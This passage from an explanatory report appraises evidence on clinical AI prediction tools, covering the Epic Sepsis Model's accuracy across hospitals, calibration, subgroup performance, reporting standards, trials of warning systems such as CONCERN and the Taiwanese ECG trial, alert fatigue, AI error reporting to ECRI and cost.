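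Epic replied that the team had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, and that each hospital must set its own. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also reports the company's argument that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is about one for every 38 stays flagged. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC covers all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have caught even fewer cases, less than a third of them.

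The definition of sepsis better explains part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that Epic had answered a less useful question. Dutta and colleagues cite another outside test that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy between Epic's data and Michigan's therefore probably came from a stricter test rather than a different hospital.

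Even so, the first version's accuracy varied from place to place. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained its results for nine hospitals in one network, where AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest were at the hospitals where sepsis was most common. The pooled AUC across three studies, two of them from Michigan, was 0.65. Those three did not include the test based on diagnosis codes.

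Other Epic models lost less accuracy. The Deterioration Index's AUC fell from 0.80 at Epic's own test sites to a pooled 0.79. The readmission model's AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.70, but that of an index for identifying patients who may need end-of-life care fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Drops are common enough that a hospital should check for one, but their size varies too much to predict.

In 2022, Epic released version 2, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same patients. Version 2 was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Its results still differed between health systems, even though each had retrained it before using it.

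| Health system | AUC, version 2 | Score that caught 60% of cases | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 60% |

The model did better at hospitals where more sepsis cases began before or soon after the patient arrived. Sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a long stay in a patient with several other illnesses, and the Michigan and Oregon data came from large referral hospitals with many such patients.

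The scores in the third column matter most to a hospital about to switch the model on, because a threshold can fail to carry over even when the AUC is good at both hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. If Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more cases but raise many more alerts.

Many hospitals have not moved to the better version. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organizations were using version 2, while more than 100 still used the original.

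### Calibration

The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether a stated risk of 20% comes true about 20% of the time. If a developer halved every risk stated by a well-calibrated model, the AUC would stay the same, but the risks would be too low.

Moving a model to a hospital where the event is rarer has a similar effect. Suppose a model is well calibrated at a hospital where 2% of patients have the event, and a hospital where 0.5% do adopts it. A stated risk of 20% means odds of one to four. Events are about a quarter as common at the second hospital, so if nothing else differs, the true odds there are about one to 16, or a risk of 6%. If that hospital gave a drug with serious side effects to every patient with a stated risk above 20%, it would treat many people who did not need it.

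A model can also underestimate risk in a new setting. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for use in general practice that researchers then tested on 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital. Two versions ranked the patients well by risk, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.84, but sepsis was 1.4 to 1.5 times as common as they predicted. If the error were the same at every level of risk, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have an actual risk of 28% to 30%.

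Dutta and colleagues measured the calibration of version 2 of the Epic model after rescaling its scores to run from 0 to 1. Predicted and observed risk differed by an average of five percentage points. This was larger than the average risk, since only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis.

Hospitals can often correct poor calibration with little effort by comparing a model's past predictions with what happened and adjusting its risk estimates. This does not change how the model ranks patients by risk, so it cannot fix a model that ranks them badly.

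### Performance in different groups of patients

A model can perform well on average but poorly for one group. Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 of the Epic model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, with the same threshold score of 25 for everyone.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 (0.7%) | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
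| 34 to 69 | 445 (2.7%) | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 (7.0%) | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

The model missed 35 of the 54 sepsis cases in the youngest group and flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis in the oldest. Lowering the threshold for young adults would catch more of their cases, since the model ranks their risk well. But changing the threshold would not solve the problem in the oldest group, because there the model is worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

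Differences by race were smaller, with a sensitivity of 63% for White patients, 60% for Black patients and 59% for Asian patients. Wong and colleagues also found no sign that race, ethnicity, sex or age affected the model's performance once they accounted for how common sepsis was in each group.

But these checks depend on the labels, and both teams' labels left out sepsis that no doctor had recognized. If doctors missed sepsis more often in one group of patients, an audit could still find similar accuracy across groups and overlook the difference in care.

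Few of the records that Xu and colleagues reviewed compared a tool's performance across patient groups. An untested tool may work equally well for every group, or better for the group that people worry about, so the lack of a comparison isn't evidence of harm. But nobody knows how well these tools work for each group, and a hospital with many patients from an untested group has good reason to check before relying on one.

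Small numbers make it hard to check a model's accuracy for some patient groups. MetroHealth had 103,818 visits in the study but only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. If the model caught 18 of them, or 60%, its true sensitivity for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Several hospitals would need to combine their results to get a more precise estimate.

### Whether researchers apply the standards

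Researchers have written many standards for this kind of work. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, lists what a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. PROBAST is a tool for judging the risk of bias in such a study, based on its participants, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome and analysis. A 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, extends it to AI and assesses a model's development separately from its testing.

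Patel and colleagues assessed the 22 studies in their review with the original PROBAST and rated a study as low risk only if it passed in all four areas. For example, they had concerns about a test of the readmission model that included only cancer patients, because its result may not apply to a hospital's other patients.

Good standards for evaluating clinical AI may not exist, despite the common complaint that researchers fail to apply them. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026), a scoping review, collected 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI, and none met its criteria for validation. To meet them, a framework had to address clinical use, require testing on independent data with attention to how researchers had gathered the data, and cover suitable performance measures. Of the 44 frameworks whose purpose was assessed, 39 were meant for research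 rather than for judging whether a tool was useful in care.

The result is weaker than it sounds because several of the 46 documents are not evaluation standards. They include a guide to writing prompts for public health work, a simulation study of sample sizes, and a survey of university guidelines on generative AI in dental education. The review also marks TRIPOD+AI as naming no performance measures, but TRIPOD+AI is meant to make authors report their methods and results, not to set a minimum level of performance.

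López Medina rated what the frameworks ask for, so the review cannot show whether researchers comply. One of the 46 documents, by Lu and colleagues, does provide evidence on compliance. They combined 15 reporting guidelines into 220 separate items and compared them with the documentation for 12 Epic models that hospitals were using. The documentation followed the guidelines inconsistently, with gaps that included external validation, monitoring and fairness. This supports the complaint, but it covers only one company's documentation and predates TRIPOD+AI.

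More recent papers on the Epic model are better. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist and reported calibration and subgroup results. But following a checklist does not guarantee a careful paper. Banerjee and colleagues followed an established guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, yet their main AUCs do not match their own table.

The complaint is partly right. Reporting standards exist, but researchers apply them unevenly. However, a team that tests a model only on held-out data can still comply fully with TRIPOD+AI if it describes that test properly. If every team complied, hospitals could see which models lack an external test, but someone would still have to run those tests.

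### Retuning and checking a model locally

A hospital only needs a model that works on its own patients, and it may be able to get one by retraining a model on local records and checking the result. On this view, a poor result at another hospital is a reason to retrain the model rather than reject it.

Dutta and colleagues provide the best support for training a model locally. Their health system trained version 2 of the Epic model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023, then ran it silently in 2024. The AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 in the three health systems where Epic had developed the model. The researchers suggest that local training explains why the model showed no visible loss of accuracy in the new setting. For the radiation-safety reports, retraining on a few hundred labelled examples raised a model's AUC on international reports from 0.56 to 0.78.

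But the sepsis studies do not show how much the retraining contributed. Tuttle and colleagues used version 2 without any local training and found an AUC of 0.86, higher than at two of the four sites where Wong and colleagues tested retrained versions. The patients and methods differed, so retraining may still help. To measure its effect, researchers would need to run the model with and without local training on the same patients, which none of these three teams did.

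Training a model on a hospital's own records can also reproduce that hospital's faults. If its doctors often recognize sepsis late, the records will label cases late, and a model trained on them may learn to warn late. Checking the model against the same records would not reveal the problem. Testing at other hospitals is therefore still useful even for a model that every buyer retrains, because it shows whether the retraining procedure works reliably in different places.

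Health systems also commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally, according to Wong and colleagues. For a large network, this check need not take long. Tuttle and colleagues' three Boston-area hospitals collected 1,049 sepsis cases in 11 weeks while running the tool without sending alerts to nurses, enough to reveal its high rate of false alarms. Small hospitals would need much longer. The two smallest in Dutta and colleagues' network had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need about nine years to collect 1,049 cases, so it would have to rely on data from similar hospitals.

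## Whether alerts and predictions reduce harm

Even a model that stays accurate at a new hospital prevents harm only if someone acts on its output and the action helps the patient. Trials show that AI warnings often change what staff do, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Two large randomized trials also reported fewer deaths. Other trials found no benefit or were too small to be conclusive, and nobody has yet established why some tools work and others don't.

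### From a correct prediction to a patient spared

A correct prediction prevents harm only if the alert reaches the right person in time, that person believes it and acts on it, and the action works. Each step fails for some patients. The table illustrates this with the invented tool from earlier, which flags 160 of 200 patients heading for harm, and made-up rates for the remaining steps.

| Step | Rate | Patients remaining |
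|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 80% | 160 |
| The right person gets the alert before staff have noticed the problem themselves | 50% | 80 |
| That person believes it and goes to the patient | 60% | 48 |
| The visit leads to a change in treatment | 75% | 36 |
| The change prevents the harm | 25% | 9 |

The tool correctly flags 160 of the 200 patients (80%) but prevents harm to only nine (4.5%). If it flagged all 200 and the other rates stayed the same, it would prevent harm to about 11. If it still flagged 160 but staff believed 90% of its alerts instead of 60%, it would prevent harm to 13 or 14. This hospital would gain more from that increase in trust than from detecting every case. But trust depends partly on accuracy, because staff are more likely to believe a tool that is usually right, and this one also raises 980 false alarms.

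An effect this small is also hard to detect. The tool would lower the share of admissions with harm from 2.00% to 1.91%, and a trial would need about 740,000 admissions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers therefore often measure a substitute for harm that changes more readily, such as the time until a patient gets antibiotics. An improvement in the substitute shows that the steps up to that point worked, but the later steps could still fail.

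### Low blood pressure during surgery

An anaesthetist warned that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall can give fluid or a drug within minutes. *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (2020) reports the HYPE trial, in which researchers at one Amsterdam hospital randomly assigned 68 surgical patients to a warning system or standard care, and 60 completed the trial. For both groups, staff tried to keep the mean pressure in the arteries at 65 millimetres of mercury or higher. Patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes below that level with the system and 32.7 minutes without it.

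Staff using the system also followed a protocol for diagnosing and treating the cause, so the trial cannot separate the predictions' effect from the protocol's. Two patients in the standard-care group and none in the other group had fatal complications, but these numbers are too small to compare.

Low blood pressure during surgery is an indirect measure of harm. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients* reports that patients whose blood pressure fell during surgery had a higher risk of kidney injury in the next three days, even after the researchers accounted for other known risks. But frail patients may be prone to both problems, in which case raising their blood pressure would not necessarily protect their kidneys.

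Trials that counted kidney injuries have found no clear benefit from software that predicts low blood pressure. *Year in Review 2025* describes a randomized pilot trial by Habicher and colleagues with 150 patients having lung surgery. When the software, called the Hypotension Prediction Index, showed a high risk, staff followed a set sequence of checks and treatments. Patients had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure, but five of 75 had a kidney injury, compared with three of 71 under standard care. A meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, reports a relative risk of kidney injury with the software of 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.36, so the software might roughly halve these injuries or increase them by about a third.

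### Colonoscopy

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. It is meant to keep the doctor from overlooking a growth, which is a kind of diagnostic error. Xu and colleagues cite several trials of such systems as successes, including two randomized trials from 2020, ENDOANGEL and the double-blind CADe-DB.

Both trials measured the detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection is more closely related to harm than a model's accuracy on stored images is, because doctors can remove an adenoma as soon as they find it. But many adenomas never become cancer. If the extra adenomas found with the software are mostly small and harmless, patients will have more tissue removed and more repeat examinations with little benefit. Researchers would have to follow patients for years to find out whether the software prevents cancer.

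### Sepsis and deterioration

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, looked for studies that compared an AI tool in live use with usual care or an earlier period. They found only nine. The table shows six of these and adds the CONCERN trial.

| Tool | Comparison | Patients or stays | Result with the tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
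| CONCERN, US | Hospital units, randomized | 60,893 | 35.6% lower risk of death, as first reported | Harm |
| ECG warning, Taiwan | Patients, randomized | 15,965 | 3.6% died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% | Harm |
| Sepsis alert to doctors and pharmacists, US | Patients, randomized | 598 | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0; 24.1 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5 | Both |
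| Sepsis alert, Thailand | Work shifts, randomized | 574 | 68.4% got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% | Substitute |
| Advance Alert Monitor, US | Hospitals with and without the tool | 43,949 | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days | Harm |
| COMPOSER, US | Before and after | 6,217 | Deaths in hospital 1.9 percentage points lower | Harm |
| TREWS, US | Alerts confirmed promptly or not | 6,877 | Deaths in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower | Harm |

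The TREWS result is the weakest evidence in the table, although the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The researchers compared patients with sepsis according to whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, and did not assign patients to have the tool or not. A well-staffed ward may confirm alerts quickly and also treat its patients better in other ways, so its patients might have done just as well without the alert. Taj and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as serious. Suchi Saria, who led the research, is chief executive of Bayesian Health, according to MedTech Dive.

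A more recent study has a similar problem. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) covers 2,906 ward patients whom the software flagged as high risk. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of this group had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the others. But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone had responded to the alert would count in the group without a response, which could make responding look protective even if it had no effect.

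A randomized trial may give a clearer answer. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a trial in which groups of patients at several hospitals start getting cardiac-arrest prediction on different, randomly chosen dates. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a company in Seoul. The team has not yet reported results.

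#### CONCERN

CONCERN is software that turns patterns in nurses' record-keeping into an hourly risk score. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and at unusual times. Its trial ran for a year in 74 units of two US health systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports the first published results, including 11.2% shorter hospital stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis.

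The researchers have since corrected the paper. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026), Yin, Li and colleagues give the corrected ratio for length of stay as 0.96, meaning stays were about 4% shorter. They still describe the risk of death as lower. The 35.6% reduction is in the rate of death at any given moment, so it does not mean that 35.6% fewer patients died.

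Patients in the CONCERN units were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unexpected transfers among the outcomes the tool was meant to reduce. The rise may well be good news, since recognising a sick patient earlier can lead to a transfer that saves their life. But it was the opposite of what was planned, so this favourable interpretation came after the result. Sepsis was not among the five outcomes named in the protocol's main aim.

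#### The Taiwanese ECG trial

The Taiwanese trial provides the strongest randomized evidence in Taj and colleagues' review that an AI warning can reduce deaths. A model used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying, and the software warned the doctor if the risk was high. There were about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the warnings.

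The benefit was concentrated in the patients whom the model classed as high risk, whose death rate was 31% lower. Taj and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution, but it is what one would expect if the warnings worked, because the warnings were about those patients. A more serious limitation is that the trial involved only 39 doctors in one country.

#### Pooled results and null results

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomized trials of monitoring outside intensive care. Six were similar enough to include in their main analysis of deaths.

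| Type of monitoring | Odds of death compared with usual care | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic alerts from fixed rules | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
| Alerts or displays from predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Continuous measurement of vital signs | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

All three results are compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm, and Yin and colleagues have very low confidence in them. The main analysis left out CONCERN and the Taiwanese ECG trial, so it does not contradict their results, but it shows that these two favourable trials cannot represent all predictive alerts.

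In one of the six, the CoMET trial of 2026, researchers randomly assigned beds to have an AI risk display switched on or off. Staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker to beds with a working display, and the analysis stopped following patients once they moved. The groups were then no longer comparable, and Yin and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review from October 2026, includes more null and mixed results. A trial by Scott and colleagues found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. Verma and colleagues found fewer deaths after a hospital introduced its tool, but when they compared this change with the change in a control group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

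Deaths may already have been falling when a hospital introduced its tool. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts across 18 studies, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing the earlier trend. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients of England's National Health Service from 2010 to 2020. The odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening tools. After the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the reduction was statistically significant in two of the three groups with digital or paper tools. The COMPOSER team modeled what would have happened without its tool, but had no comparison hospital without the tool over the same months.

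### Whether one clear action explains success

Xu and colleagues argue that the tools with real clinical benefit, such as those for blood-pressure prediction and colonoscopy, had outputs that led directly to one specific action. They argue that sepsis alerts have had more variable results because several people must interpret them and pass them on.

But the researchers judged blood-pressure prediction and colonoscopy by substitute measures rather than by harm itself. When they counted kidney injuries instead of minutes of low pressure, the benefit was no longer clear, even though staff had a set response to each warning. Another Taiwanese trial that Taj and colleagues reviewed, with 13,631 hospital patients, had a similar result. An ECG program alerted doctors to patients whose hearts might be pumping weakly, and the natural next step was a heart scan. New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5%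 of patients, but deaths within 30 days were about the same (4.3% and 4.5%). Treatment for a weak heart may take longer than 30 days to save lives.

The studies that reported fewer deaths fit the explanation even less well. According to KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes*, Sarah Rossetti, who led the CONCERN trial, said the system does not tell staff what to do. The score prompts the team to discuss the patient. The Taiwanese mortality warning gave doctors a patient's risk of death, which could have many causes and call for different treatments. With Advance Alert Monitor, nurses at a remote centre reviewed hourly scores and decided whether to contact the hospital's rapid response team. Xu and colleagues expect this kind of layered response to be unreliable.

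Clear responsibility for responding to an alert may matter more than having a single action to take. The remote nurses were assigned to review the scores, so an alert was less likely to be overlooked among other duties. With COMPOSER, patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse who acknowledged the alert recorded that they intended to tell the doctor immediately. In the Kenyan clinics, officers could disregard the tool's advice and often did.

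This explanation is also unproven, because the studies differ in their patients and models as well as in how staff responded. Yin and colleagues found no randomized trial that directly compared the three types of monitoring, and they did not compare ways of responding to an alert. Researchers could test both explanations by giving every ward the same model and randomly assigning wards to a fixed action, a named person to respond, or neither.

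### Measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue makes staff less likely to believe a warning, so the warning may not prevent harm. Filtering can reduce the number of drug alerts, but a hospital also needs to know how staff respond to the alerts that remain.

Three measures of how staff respond to alerts are useful: the acceptance rate (the share of alerts that staff act on), the override rate (the share they dismiss), and the time from alert to action. The first two can mislead if nobody checks which alerts were correct.

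| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 20 | 20 |
| Correct alerts that staff accepted | 18 | 10 |
| Wrong alerts that staff accepted | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 80% | 80% |

The override rate is the same in both months, but staff dismissed 2 correct alerts in the first month and 10 in the sixth. The hospital would have to review a sample of dismissed alerts every month to notice the change. It should also measure the time from the alert to the bedside visit or treatment, since clicking "accept" does not itself help the patient. Yin and colleagues recommend recording why staff did not respond, which could help distinguish fatigue from a shortage of nurses.

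Xu and colleagues found that few studies report such measures, but *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* does so for TREWS, which raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. At the hospital in that study, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, which makes a false alarm less likely but may delay the warning.

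Staff may tolerate many false alarms if alerts are rare. Only about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, but each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. A hospital should therefore track how many alerts each person receives, as well as the share that are correct.

### Harm that the tools can add

Staff who rely on a tool may stop looking for the cases it misses. The hypothetical tool misses 40 of the 200 patients heading for harm. Suppose staff used to notice 30 of those 40 themselves, but now overlook 12 of the 30 because no alert appeared. If treatment would have prevented harm in a quarter of those 12, three more patients are harmed.

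False alarms can also injure patients. If 60 of the tool's 980 false flags lead to unnecessary treatment, and one in 20 of those treatments causes harm, the tool harms three more patients. In total, it spares nine patients and harms six, so three fewer patients are harmed overall. A trial can capture both effects by counting deaths or injuries in all patients. Measuring only how quickly patients with sepsis get antibiotics leaves out the people who got antibiotics without having sepsis.

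There is some evidence that doctors overtreat low blood pressure when they use software that predicts it. In *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a retrospective study of major surgery on the aorta, patients whose doctors used the software had more episodes of high blood pressure. The paper also cites a study that linked the software to greater blood loss, and a trial of 678 older patients with chronic high blood pressure in which both overly high and overly low pressures were associated with more kidney injuries. Overtreatment could explain why reducing low pressure has not clearly protected patients' kidneys, but nobody has shown that it does.

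AI tools do not always lead to more tests. In the Taiwanese trial of alerts for weak hearts, doctors ordered about as many heart scans with the tool as without it. The scans found a weak heart 34.2% of the time with the tool and 20.2% of the time without it, apparently because the tool helped doctors choose which patients to scan.

There is less evidence on how often staff rely too heavily on AI or follow its mistakes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025), a preliminary look at events reported in Pennsylvania, lists over-reliance, excessive notifications, and wrong recommendations based on incomplete records among the concerns experts have raised. These risks are plausible, but the list does not show how many patients they have affected.

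### Reporting AI errors

In August 2026, ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors by AI tools, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*. The network has collected reports of medical device problems since 1972. Health workers can now also report wrong AI outputs or unsafe behaviour, even if someone caught the problem before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the person who sent it, and may warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

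ECRI argues that health care has no central system for tracking how often AI tools are wrong or how often their errors reach patients. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the year before the survey, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

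The 9% is a share of respondents, not of AI outputs or patients, so it cannot be used to estimate how often AI causes harm. Respondents most often encountered tools that transcribe and summarize consultations (37%), but these tools did not necessarily make the most errors. The 35% who were unsure may be the most informative figure, because people cannot report an error they did not recognize.

ECRI does not appear to have published any findings from the expanded network yet. The reports it receives should help identify new kinds of failure, such as a software update that makes a tool misread a laboratory value. They will not give an error rate, because reporting is voluntary and ECRI would also need to know how many times staff used each tool. A hospital that documents each use of a tool, as ECRI recommends for diagnosis, could better estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of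 those uses.

### Cost

Xu and colleagues found only four formal economic evaluations, and these took different viewpoints. Studies in Spain and the Netherlands estimated cost-effectiveness over patients' lifetimes, a German study did so from the viewpoint of public health insurers, and an English study estimated the effect on the health service's budget over one year. Xu and colleagues warn that reported returns on AI often omit the cost of installing and running it, and sometimes count extra revenue as a saving. Staff time can also be a large cost. If each of the invented tool's 1,140 flags took ten minutes to check, staff would spend 190 hours on them, or about 21 hours for each of the nine patients spared.
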